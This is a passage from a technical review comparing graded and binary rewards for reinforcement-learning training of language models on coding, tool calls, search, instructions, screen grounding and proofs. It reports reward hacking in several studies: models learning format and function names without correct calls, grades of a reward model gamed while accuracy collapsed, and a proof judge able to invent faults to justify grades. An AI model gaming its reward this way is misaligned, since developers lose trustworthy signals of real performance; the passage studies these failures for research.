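In the experiments with clear gains, passing every test also had a strong influence on training. Sun and colleagues switched to a binary reward, while VeRPO included one throughout. VeRPO's weighted score beat ordinary GRPO even without the binary reward, but adding it improved the results further. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues did not combine the plain pass rate with a binary reward.

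Their two-stage run switched to a binary reward but showed no gain, which seems to contradict the *Manufactoria* result. Less practice may partly explain the difference. The *Manufactoria* model was given each puzzle about 29 times in the 450 steps before its sudden improvement, while the model in the two-stage run was given each problem only about nine times after the switch. A longer run might have produced a similar jump on some of the hardest problems, but only if the warm-up had led to at least a few correct programs for the binary reward to reinforce.

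## Tool calls, search and instructions: why comparisons disagree

Outside programming, published comparisons of graded and binary rewards contradict each other. Two 2025 papers studied models from the same family trained to call software tools. Detailed partial credit beat exact matching in one, while a binary reward beat partial credit in the other. Two 2026 papers on training models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia report conflicting results for the same pair of rewards. Comparing the exact scoring rules resolves only part of the conflict.

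### Credit for each part of a tool call

A model calls a tool by writing a structured request that names a function and gives a value for each of its parameters. To book a restaurant table, it might name a booking function and fill in the restaurant, date, time and number of guests. If the training data include the correct call, a checker can compare the model's call with it part by part.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, gave up to one point for choosing the right tools, up to one point per call for the right parameter names, and one point for every correct value. They then rescaled the total:

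correctness score = 6 × (points earned / points available) − 3

The correctness score runs from −3 to 3, and a correctly formatted response earns 1 more. A call with only the time wrong earns five of the six points available for the restaurant booking, which gives it a correctness score of 2 and a total of 3, compared with 4 for a perfect call.

Three stricter rewards gave less credit for partly correct calls. One required exact tool names and parameter names but still credited each value separately. Another credited a call's arguments only if all of them were right. The strictest gave 3 if the whole set of calls matched and −3 otherwise. All three kept the separate point for format, so even the strictest wasn't binary, because wrong calls scored −2 in the right format and −3 in the wrong one.

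The figures are overall accuracies on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use:

| Credit for correctness | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every name and value | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |
| Exact names, separate values | 40.71% | 52.06% | 39.82% |
| All of a call's arguments together | 37.65% | 51.36% | 38.62% |
| Whole set of calls | 36.72% | 51.40% | 35.95% |

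The most detailed reward did best for all three models, but its lead over whole-set matching ranged from 1.6 to 9.5 points, and it helped different models on different tasks. For the 1.5B model, the two rewards were almost level on synthetic requests (78.0% against 76.4%). The gap came from real users' requests (60.7% against 41.3%) and from recognising when no available tool fits (56.4% against 12.2%). The Llama model recognised when no tool fits equally well under both rewards, and its largest gap was on synthetic requests (74.4% against 52.0%). The gains should have been more alike if partial credit simply turned nearly right calls into right ones.

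### A binary reward that beat partial credit

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, reached the opposite conclusion with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their binary reward was 1 if the model wrote its reasoning and its call in the required format and got every part of the call right. One alternative gave 0.2 for the format alone. Another gave a further 0.2 for the right function name. They tested the models on the single-turn parts of the same benchmark:

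| Reward | Synthetic requests | Real users' requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 89.25% | 80.38% | 84.82% |
| With 0.2 for format | 87.83% | 79.64% | 83.74% |
| With 0.2 for format and 0.2 for function name | 88.54% | 76.61% | 82.58% |
| Binary, reasoning format not required | 87.63% | 76.24% | 81.94% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to reward hacking, in which the model learns the format and the function names without getting the whole call right. They don't count such responses, so this explanation is a guess. The model trained with the binary reward also scored 2.9 points lower when the required reasoning format was dropped, a larger drop than either kind of partial credit caused.

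The two papers paid for very different things. For the restaurant booking, their rewards would be:

| Response | *ToolRL*, detailed | *ToolRL*, whole set | *Tool-N1*, format and name | *Tool-N1*, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right format, unrelated tool | −2 | −2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Right tool and parameter names, all four values wrong | 0 | −2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| One value wrong | 3 | −2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Everything right | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

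The detailed reward scores a call with one wrong value higher than a call with four wrong values. The *Tool-N1* reward gives both 0.4, so once the model has picked the right function, it earns nothing extra for getting only some of the values right.

The losing reward in *ToolRL*, whole-set matching, also closely resembles a losing reward in *Tool-N1*. If we rescale it so that the worst failure is 0 and full success is 1, a wrong call in the right format is worth one seventh, or about 0.14, which is close to the 0.2 that *Tool-N1* gave for format. *ToolRL* found that detailed credit works better than credit for format, and *Tool-N1* found that giving no partial credit works better than giving credit for format. Both findings can be true, and neither paper compared detailed credit with a strictly binary reward.

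In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with a graded reward that gives 0.2 for format, 0.3 for tool names and 0.5 for arguments. A booking with one wrong value would get 0.875. Their code also supports a binary reward modelled on *Tool-N1*, but they report results only for the graded one.

After GRPO training on a dataset called ToolACE, the 4B model's accuracy on another dataset, xLAM, fell from 76.6% to 41.4%. A model trained to imitate the correct calls in ToolACE scored 75.5% on xLAM. The graded reward may have caused the drop, or GRPO may have caused it with any reward. The missing runs would have helped to show which explanation is right.

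### A small search agent that doesn't finish

In search tasks, the model writes a query, reads the passages that come back, and repeats this until it gives an answer. Jayadas and colleagues trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. They compared three rewards: exact match, token-F1, and token-F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer. They ran each reward with three random seeds and kept everything else the same.

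They tested the models on about 52,000 questions from seven benchmarks. The untrained model gave an exact match on 9.2% of them, averaged over the benchmarks. These are the best results within the first 180 training steps:

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-F1 with format minimum | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Token-F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
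| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |

The exact-match reward came last with all three seeds, even though the test counted exact matches. If the choice of reward made no difference, there would be a 1 in 27 chance of the exact-match reward coming last every time, and a 1 in 9 chance of some reward doing so.

Jayadas and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint (saved version of the model) using the same questions on which they report its score. This inflates every score, perhaps by different amounts. They consider only the 6.9-point gap at seed 44 clearly larger than this effect.

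The models trained on exact match did worse mainly because they more often failed to give a usable answer. On the benchmarks that need several linked facts, 22.8% of their responses ended without one, compared with 12.7% for token-F1 and 5.0% for token-F1 with the format minimum. All three groups of models did best on questions where they searched twice and then finished. On those questions, the exact-match models were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for token-F1 and 34.1% for token-F1 with the format minimum. However, these percentages don't cover the same questions, because the models trained on each reward left a different set unfinished.

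The scoring rules may explain this. A response that reached the 8,192-token limit scored zero, and over 60% of responses reached it at the start of training. A response that finished with a wrong answer also scored zero under exact match, but it could get partial credit for its wording under the other two rewards. Those two rewards therefore also encouraged the model to finish within the limit.

Groups in which every response got the same score probably made the problem worse. In the first ten steps, fewer than 5% of responses were exact matches, and each group had only five responses. If the match rate were 4.6% and all questions were equally hard, about 79% of these groups would contain no exact match, compared with 47% for groups of 16. Jayadas and colleagues didn't record how scores varied within groups, and they point out that larger groups might fix the problem without partial credit.

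*R1-Searcher* (2025) also found that token-F1 worked better than exact match with a 7B model. Jayadas and colleagues describe this comparison as a side experiment with a single seed, so it supports their ranking only weakly.

### When a search agent stops answering

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, got the opposite ranking on the same seven benchmarks. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using PPO instead of GRPO:

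| Reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, token-F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, token-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-F1 | 39.1% | 47.1% | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| Exact match | 42.2% | 49.6% | 29.7% | 35.2% |
| Token-F1 with penalties | 42.9% | 52.5% | 32.1% | 40.0% |

Training on token-F1 produced lower scores even when the test measured token-F1. The average score sometimes dropped sharply during training because the model answered a smaller share of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed about the same.

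Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to missing and wrong answers both scoring zero, which means the model loses nothing by not answering. That can't explain why token-F1 did worse than exact match, which also gives zero to both. An answer's token-F1 is never lower than its exact-match score, so token-F1 rewards answering at least as much. Jayadas and colleagues also trained on plain token-F1, with no extra credit for format, and their model didn't stop answering. They say nobody yet knows what triggers the collapse.

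The training procedures differed in ways that could matter. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), *R1-Searcher* used two training stages. The first rewarded only correct format and use of the search tool, and the second added token-F1. A model that has already learned to search and answer in the right format may be less likely to stop answering, though this is untested.

Xu and colleagues stopped the collapse by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the model never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered. Like the format minimum, the second penalty makes a wrong answer worth 0.1 more than no answer. With both penalties, training with a token-F1 reward led to higher exact-match scores than training with an exact-match reward, by 0.7 points on the larger model and 2.4 on the smaller one.

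The improvement over plain token-F1 shows that the penalties helped. But their tables don't include exact match with the same penalties, so the lead over exact match could come from the penalties, the partial credit or both.

### A checklist or a single verdict

Tool calls and search answers have references to compare against, but for open-ended instructions the checker is often another language model, which makes mistakes. Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Cohere, on 56,339 prompts with requirements such as a length limit or a forbidden word. In some runs, the reward was the share of checklist items that a judge model marked as met. In others, it was the judge's single yes-or-no verdict on the whole response.

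On IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly, the model scored 73.9% before training. With a judge of 20 billion parameters, the checklist raised this to 84.2% and the single verdict to 80.8%. With a judge of 120 billion, the checklist reached 85.0% and the single verdict 85.6%. Partial credit thus helped with the weaker judge but made little difference with the stronger one.

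The judges were much better at assessing single requirements than whole responses. The smaller judge accepted only 47.7% of correct responses and rejected 66.2% of incorrect ones when it assessed each response as a whole. When it assessed one requirement at a time, it recognised 87.3% of those met and 71.7% of those missed. Some of the rejected responses may have had real faults that the program couldn't detect, such as listing the wrong kind of book.

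These rates give a rough estimate of how well each reward separates a correct response from a near miss. Suppose a prompt has six requirements, which is typical of the checklists, and the near miss fails one of them. With the smaller judge, the correct response averages 0.87 on the checklist and the near miss averages 0.77. The gap is only 0.10, but averaging six judgments reduces the standard deviation to about 0.14. A single verdict gives averages of 0.48 and 0.34, a gap of 0.14, but its standard deviation is about 0.49.

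Dividing each gap by its standard deviation gives the figures below. The middle column is for a binary reward that asks the same six questions and pays only if the judge answers yes to all of them:

| Judge | Share of items met | 1 if all six items pass | Single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 120 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The checklist's advantage over the single verdict is large with the smaller judge and small with the larger judge, which roughly matches the training results. But the binary reward in the middle column does as well. By this measure, the benefit comes from asking narrow questions rather than from giving partial credit. The calculation assumes that the judge's errors on different items are independent and that its verdicts are as accurate on near misses as on other failures. It also leaves out what partial credit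 adds when every response in a group fails.

The quality of the checking mattered more than the form of the reward. After 200 steps with checklists from DeepSeek-R1, the model trained with the 20-billion-parameter judge scored 82.4%. When the untrained policy was the judge instead, the score stayed at 73.8%. When the untrained policy wrote the checklists and the 20-billion-parameter judge applied them, the score reached 75.1%.

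### The comparisons side by side

The last column gives accuracy with the graded reward minus accuracy with the stricter reward, in percentage points. For Qian and colleagues, the stricter reward is whole-set matching plus a separate point for format.

| Comparison | Accuracy before training | Responses per group | Partial credit for | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B | 19% | 4 | Each name and value | +9.5 |
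| Qian and colleagues, Llama 3B | 22% | 4 | Each name and value | +8.2 |
| Qian and colleagues, Qwen 3B | 33% | 4 | Each name and value | +1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | 68% or 77% | 5 | Format | −1.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | 68% or 77% | 5 | Format and function name | −2.2 |
| Jayadas and colleagues, 0.8B | 9% | 5 | Shared words | +3.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, 3B | 6% | none (PPO) | Shared words | −0.9 |
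| Xu and colleagues, 7B | 17% | none (PPO) | Shared words | −3.1 |
| Dash and colleagues, 20-billion judge | 74% | 8 | Each requirement | +3.4 |
| Dash and colleagues, 120-billion judge | 74% | 8 | Each requirement | −0.6 |

Accuracies before training can be compared only within a paper. An untrained 7B Qwen model scored 42% in Qian and colleagues' tests, which include multi-turn conversations, but 68% in one of Zhang and colleagues' tables and 77% in another.

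### How rare full success was

Partial credit should help most when the model rarely succeeds, as it did in programming. The tool-calling results fit this well. Among Qian and colleagues' three models, the benefit shrank as accuracy before training rose. Zhang and colleagues' model already got most calls right, so under a binary reward, plenty of groups would have contained both correct and incorrect calls. They also found that binary-reward training improved their 0.5B and 1.5B models much less than the larger ones, as we would expect if the small models seldom produced a perfect call.

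The 0.8B search agent fits this pattern too, but Xu and colleagues' 3B agent may not. Before reinforcement learning, it answered only 5.5% of questions correctly with a standard search prompt, yet token-F1 didn't help. Jayadas and colleagues measured 19.9% for an instruction-tuned 3B model of the same generation, also before reinforcement learning. The model version and the prompt affect how often the model succeeds at the start, so this case is weak evidence either way.

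Dash and colleagues' model succeeded on 74% of test prompts before training, so rare success can't explain why it still gained from the checklist. A more likely explanation is that the judge was unreliable, because the checklist's advantage disappeared when the judge improved.

### What the partial credit paid for

In tool calling, credit for each argument helped, but credit for format and function name didn't. In another test of this in *ToolRL*, Qian and colleagues shrank the range of the correctness score from 6 points to 2 and left the format point alone, which raised format's share of the reward's range from a seventh to a third. A model can earn the format point on every response without ever choosing the right tool. Accuracy fell for all three models, by 6.7 points for the 1.5B model and by less than 2 for the others.

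Something similar happened in search, but there it was useful to reward an easy behaviour. The 0.8B agent needed to learn to finish its responses, and Xu and colleagues' agents needed to keep answering, so a small reward for doing so addressed the fault. The same 0.1 reward might not help a model that already finishes every response.

Both search papers compared plain token-F1 with exact match, so differences in what earned partial credit can't explain why their results disagree. The disagreement must come from the models, the training procedure, the data or chance.

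### Model size and group size

Model size alone doesn't explain when graded rewards help. In search, token-F1 did better than a binary reward at 0.8B, slightly worse at 3B, and better in some comparisons but worse in others at 7B. The tool-calling results appear to follow size more closely, with graded rewards helping models up to 3B and hurting at 7B, but the smaller models also succeeded less often and received more detailed credit.

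Group size can't explain the tool-calling conflict either, because Qian and colleagues used groups of four and Zhang and colleagues used groups of five. Group size probably matters when success is rare, as in the calculation for the 0.8B agent.

PPO's lack of groups may matter more. PPO compares a response with a trained network's estimate, so it doesn't lose its signal when every response to a prompt scores the same. Partial credit therefore has one less problem to fix in Xu and colleagues' PPO runs. They didn't repeat the reward comparison with GRPO, but they did compare the two algorithms using the exact-match reward. On the 3B model, GRPO scored 31.5% and PPO 29.7%, a difference twice as large as the one between the exact-match and plain token-F1 rewards.

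### How long training lasted

If partial credit mainly speeds up early learning, a short experiment will overstate its value. In programming, a pass-rate reward's early lead over a binary one disappeared with more training. In search, Jayadas and colleagues trained only seed 44 for a full pass through the data, about 310 steps, and that run shows part of the same pattern. Between steps 180 and 310, the exact-match model's best score rose from 24.9% to 31.8%, passing token-F1 with the format minimum, at 30.9%. Plain token-F1 rose to 35.2%, but its lead over exact match fell from 6.9 points to 3.4.

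The exact-match model was still slow to finish at that point, making 6.2 searches per question compared with 3.4 for plain token-F1, and 36% of its responses hit the token limit. More training might or might not have closed the rest of the gap.

Partial-credit runs can also get worse with longer training. Xu and colleagues describe the first 250 steps of their token-F1 run as stable, so a shorter experiment could have missed the collapse. Even in the 0.8B study, one plain token-F1 run lost much of its test accuracy between steps 130 and 190 before recovering. Reporting each run's best checkpoint hides this drop, but a developer who had stopped training at step 160 would have noticed it.

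## How many levels, and how far apart

A developer who gives partial credit has to choose how many levels to use, how far apart to put them, and whether a failure can score higher than a success. Few experiments change only one of these, but those that do suggest that spacing and order matter more than the number of levels.

### Two, four, six or eight levels

Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, trained models to find items on a computer screen. The model gets a screenshot and an instruction, such as "Open a new tab", and replies with the coordinates of a point. The point is correct if it falls inside the rectangle around the right item. They trained a preliminary three-billion-parameter model using RLOO and four rewards, which differed in how many values they could take between −1 and 1:

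| Levels | MMBench-GUI | OSWorld-G | ScreenSpot-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 52.4% | 65.1% |
| 4 | 80.4% | 62.6% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| 6 | 81.0% | 63.1% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| 8 | 80.6% | 61.5% | 52.3% | 64.8% |

The averages span 0.4 points, and the binary reward is within 0.1 of the best. That 0.1 difference may be a rounding error, since the three scores in the top row average 65.2%. There is only one result per reward. In a separate test by Feizi and colleagues, switching from GRPO to RLOO also moved the average by 0.4 points. They chose six levels, but these results give no reason to prefer six to two.

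Partial credit could help only a little here because the model already found most of the items before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the finished 3B model's average on the same three benchmarks by only 1.6 points.

Extra levels bring diminishing returns even when the checker is perfect. Suppose response quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the scale divides that range into L equal bands. The correlation between a response's band and its true quality is √(1 − 1/L²), which is 0.87 for two bands, 0.97 for four and 0.99 for eight.

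Where the cuts fall can matter much more. If a binary reward accepts only the best 1% of responses, its correlation with quality is 0.17. Adding a second cut halfway up the range raises the correlation to 0.87, provided each level's score equals the average quality of its responses. On a hard task, one well-placed middle level could therefore provide most of what a finer scale would.

### A scale with uneven steps

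The six-level scale that Feizi and colleagues adopted shows how hand-picked gaps between levels can have side effects. A miss scores −1, −0.5 or −0.1, depending on how far the point lies from the rectangle. A hit scores 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on how far inside it lies. Crossing the edge can therefore raise the reward by only 0.2, while moving from just inside the edge to the centre can raise it by 0.9, although the benchmarks count both points as correct.

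The formula divides a hit's distance from the edge by half the rectangle's diagonal, and the top score of 1 requires a ratio of at least 0.5. If the distance is measured to the nearest edge, only a rectangle whose long side is less than about 1.7 times its short side can earn a 1. A click at the exact centre of a button four times as wide as it is tall has a ratio of only 0.24, so it scores 0.5. Because RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a wide button then has less influence on training than a square icon.

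Feizi and colleagues also tried a continuous reward, equal to 1 minus the distance from the rectangle as a share of the largest possible distance. They found that it gave a weak signal. It has more levels than any of the four scales in the table, but it barely separates a hit from a near miss, which is the most important distinction. A miss by 2% of the largest possible distance scores 0.98, while a hit scores 1.

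### Linear and squared credit

*RefineRL* compares linear credit, the share of tests passed before the first failure, with the square of that share. With ten tests, the rewards are:

| Program | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the first five tests, fails the sixth | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Passes the first nine tests, fails the tenth | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Passes all ten | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each test is worth 0.1 with linear credit. With squared credit, the first test is worth 0.01 and the last 0.19. (A program that fails only the first test gets 0 either way.)

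The spacing between reward levels can decide whether the trainer reinforces a half-right program. Suppose that in a group of four programs, two fail the first test and score 0, one passes half the tests, and one passes them all. With linear credit, the mean reward is 0.375, so the half-right program is above the mean and has a GRPO advantage of 0.30. With squared credit, its reward drops to 0.25, which is below the new mean of 0.3125, and its advantage is −0.15. If the other three programs all scored 0, the half-right program would have the same advantage with either reward, so squaring has the most effect once full successes start to appear.

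Squaring also strengthens the earlier guarantee about the best policy. With ten tests, a failed attempt can score at most 0.9 with linear credit and 0.81 with squared credit. If the highest possible success rate is 95%, the policy with the best average score must succeed at least 50% of the time with linear credit and 74% with squared credit.

The *RefineRL* researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-2507, on each reward. They tested it on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems, first with a single attempt and then with up to 16 rounds in which the model could test and revise its program:

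| Training reward | One attempt, older set | One attempt, newer set | With revision, older set | With revision, newer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 62.65% | 55.21% | 71.29% | 62.07% |
| Binary | 64.22% | 55.36% | 70.55% | 61.43% |
| Linear | 68.23% | 59.86% | 74.03% | 65.07% |
| Squared | 70.40% | 61.57% | 75.97% | 67.82% |

Squared credit beat linear credit in every column, by 1.7 to 2.8 points. The two sets have 167 and 175 problems, so the gap is only three to five problems, and each reward was used to train just one model. These results are modest evidence for wider spacing near the top of the scale.

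The larger gap, between the graded rewards and the binary one, is harder to interpret because the binary run hardly learned anything. By contrast, DeepCoder's binary reward raised a larger model's LiveCodeBench score by 7.6 points. The binary run in *RefineRL* may have learned so little because about half of the training prompts asked the model to revise an earlier attempt, which could have made full success rarer, but the researchers didn't test this.

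### Keeping failures below successes

When the grades come from a reward model instead of tests, a wrong answer can outscore a correct one. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model for mathematics on 750 responses to problems with hard-to-check answers. At the most lenient cutoff they tried, it accepted 92% of the correct responses but also 46% of the wrong ones. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong responses, but only 68% of the correct ones.

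Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), uses the checker to divide a group into correct and incorrect responses. The reward model then ranks responses only against others in the same set. Let x be a response's reward-model score, rescaled so that the lowest in its set is 0 and the highest is 1. The reward is:

Incorrect: −α + 2αx

Correct: 1 − β + 2βx

With α and β at 0.05, HERO scores wrong answers between −0.05 and 0.05 and correct answers between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose the reward model gives two wrong answers −1 and 3, and two correct answers 2 and 6. These raw scores put one wrong answer above a correct one. HERO rescales the wrong answers to −0.05 and 0.05, and the correct answers to 0.95 and 1.05.

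This puts the advantages in the right order but doesn't guarantee that each has the right sign. If every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO still reinforces the one the reward model scores highest, however narrow the band.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that the checker handled well or on 2,000 that it didn't. The scores are averages over four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two with answers that another model had to judge:

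| Training problems | Reward | Easily checked benchmarks | Hard-to-check benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easily checked | Binary checker | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easily checked | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Binary checker | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 48.2% and 47.1%. HERO also had the highest averages with a second model, OctoThinker-8B.

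A further comparison suggests that keeping the order helped. Tao and colleagues tried simply adding the checker's score and the reward model's score, with three different weights. The best mixture averaged 58.7% on the easily checked benchmarks, about the same as the binary checker alone. HERO without its other component, a weight that emphasises prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, reached 60.8%. (That weight multiplies every score in a group equally, so it would cancel out in a trainer that divides by the group's standard deviation.)

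Tao and colleagues also tested grading only the correct responses or only the incorrect ones. On the easily checked benchmarks, the average score was 59.4% with neither group graded, 60.3% with only correct responses graded, 61.4% with only incorrect responses graded, and 62.0% with both graded. Giving partial credit to incorrect responses thus helped more than ranking correct ones, though the differences are small.

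The best width for the bands depended on the training problems. With easily checked problems, widening them from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the average from 62.0% to 59.4%. With a mixture of easily checked and hard-to-check problems, a width of 0.1 worked best.

Without the checker, the reward model's grades were easy to game. In a run on hard-to-check problems, the average grade rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150.

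### Three grades for a proof

A proof often has no final answer for a rule to check, so the judge's own grade has to separate success from failure. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, use much the same scale as NVIDIA's olympiad system: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or critical gap. Experts graded a sample of proofs on this scale, and the developers trained a judge to match them. If the expert's grade is s and the judge's is s′, the judge earns

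1 − |s′ − s|

as long as its report has the right format. A judge that is one grade out earns 0.5, and a judge that is two grades out earns nothing.

This spacing encourages an unsure judge to choose the middle. Suppose a proof has a 40% chance of deserving 1, a 40% chance of deserving 0 and a 20% chance of deserving 0.5. A grade of 1 or 0 earns 0.5 on average, while a grade of 0.5 earns 0.6, even though it is the least likely to be right. A reward for exact agreement would favour 1 or 0 instead.

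The judge could also earn full reward by giving the right grade and inventing faults to justify it. Shao and colleagues trained the model to check the judge's reports too, and multiplied the judge's reward by a score for whether the faults were real and justified the grade. The average quality score of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before.

The model that writes the proofs must also grade its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, which lies between 0 and 1. These weights keep the order intact:

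| Proof's grade | Lowest possible reward | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

A proof can't outscore one with a higher grade by having a better self-assessment, as long as both follow the required format. This would no longer hold if the self-assessment had a weight above one third.

### Why a coarse scale may suit a fallible judge

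Suppose a judge estimates a proof's quality with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1, then rounds to the nearest grade. If the true quality is 0.5 and the possible grades are 0, 0.5 and 1, the judge gives the wrong grade only when the error exceeds 0.25, which happens about 1% of the time. With grades in steps of 0.1, the judge gives the wrong grade whenever the error exceeds 0.05, which happens about 62% of the time.

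GRPO makes these small errors harmful. The three-grade scale gives eight equally good proofs of this quality the same grade about 90% of the time, so the rewards correctly produce no update. The finer scale almost always gives some of them different grades, and GRPO amplifies those differences.

Coarse grades have drawbacks too. They hide real differences of 0.1, and a tiny error can move the grade of a proof near a boundary by half the scale. The same judge would give a proof with a true quality of 0.75 a grade of 0.5 half the time and 1 the other half. A coarse scale therefore works best when its boundaries mark differences that the judge can recognise, such as the one between an omitted detail and a fatal gap. Shao and colleagues used three grades, and their system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but they didn't compare three grades with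 a finer scale.

Direct evidence on how judges use different scales is mixed. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models to grade the same material from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores match exactly. Once rescaled, each model's grades on the three scales agreed closely for toxic language (0.95 on average) and moral choices (0.96). Agreement was lower for open-ended chatbot answers (0.74), with one small model at only 0.48.

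Twelve graduate students also graded 150 of the items. The figures show how well the models' average grades agreed with theirs:

| Scale | All items | Sentence similarity | Summaries | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.905 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.463 | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.928 | 0.567 | 0.470 |

The shortest scale did best overall, but the longest came second, and each scale did best on at least one kind of material, with only 25 items of each kind. The judges could use fractions on every scale, so a grade of 3.7 out of 5 was as precise as 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore tests the range of numbers rather than the number of levels, and it gives only indirect support for coarse grades.

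Another option is to ask for a coarse verdict but define it with a finer grading guide. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) gives the judge a guide that describes grades from 0 to 7, but asks only whether the proof is correct (6 or 7) or incorrect (0 to 5). The guide describes both 5 and 6 as "largely correct", so the cutoff falls inside a single description. Even a judge that follows the guide perfectly may have no clear basis for choosing a verdict on a proof that fits that description.

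A developer can also build a fine scale by adding up yes-or-no decisions on separate criteria. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compares this kind of reward with a judge's overall rating, and describes the overall rating as noisy and the separate decisions as reliable. This agrees with the earlier finding that a weaker judge was much more accurate on single requirements than on whole responses.

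### Changing the reward during training

A developer can change the reward scale during training. On the *Manufactoria* puzzles, switching from the pass rate to a binary reward succeeded, though neither reward worked alone. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, tested gradual changes from graded to binary rewards and from binary to graded on grade-school mathematics problems.

The "hard" reward gave 1 for the correct answer and 0.2 for the right format with a wrong answer, so it wasn't strictly binary. The "continuous" reward combined closeness to the correct number with scores for predictable wording, features of the reasoning such as its length and mathematical symbols, and consistency between the reasoning and the answer. Two schedules moved steadily from one reward to the other between steps 50 and 150 of a 200-step run:

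| Reward | Test accuracy | Average training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% | 0.287 |
| Continuous | 28% | 0.589 |
| Continuous, then hard | 33% | 0.588 |
| Hard, then continuous | 33% | 0.589 |

The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that the schedules make training faster and more stable than either reward alone. The hard reward gave the best accuracy, and the schedule that ended with it had the least stable rewards of the four runs. According to the results table, all four runs reached their highest accuracy by step 5, before either schedule had begun to change.

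The ranking is also uncertain. Sahoo used one random seed and 100 test problems, so the seven-point gap between the hard reward and the schedules is about one standard error. The accuracies are surprisingly low for a four-billion-parameter model. Palandye and colleagues trained a model an eighth of the size with a binary reward, and it solved 54% of problems from the same collection. Formatting or another part of the set-up may have limited all four of Sahoo's runs.

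The speed of the change may also matter. Qian and colleagues found signs that abrupt changes in the reward's scale harmed training for their tool-using models, and that moving gradually from simple goals to more detailed ones worked better. Their schedules made the reward more detailed over time, the opposite of what the successful *Manufactoria* run did. Sahoo's model, unlike the *Manufactoria* model, could already solve some problems without partial credit.

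## A middle level for declining to answer

Some three-level rewards use the middle level to discourage guessing rather than to mark progress. A correct answer gets the highest score, a wrong answer gets the lowest, and "I don't know" gets a score in between.

### Why guessing pays

With an ordinary binary reward, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam with no penalty for mistakes. A student who guesses someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, which is better than leaving the question blank. The researchers prove that under such a reward, declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about which answer is right.

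Kalai et al. asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their argument is mainly about tests, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for declining. The same reasoning applies to training, where every group that contains both a correct answer and a refusal makes declining less likely.

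### How sure the model should be

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then

average score for answering = p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c

This is above 0, the score for declining, only when

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50% for c = 1, 75% for c = 3 and 90% for c = 9. A model that is 60% likely to be right should answer when c = 1, for an average reward of 0.2, and decline when c = 3, since answering would average −0.6. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.

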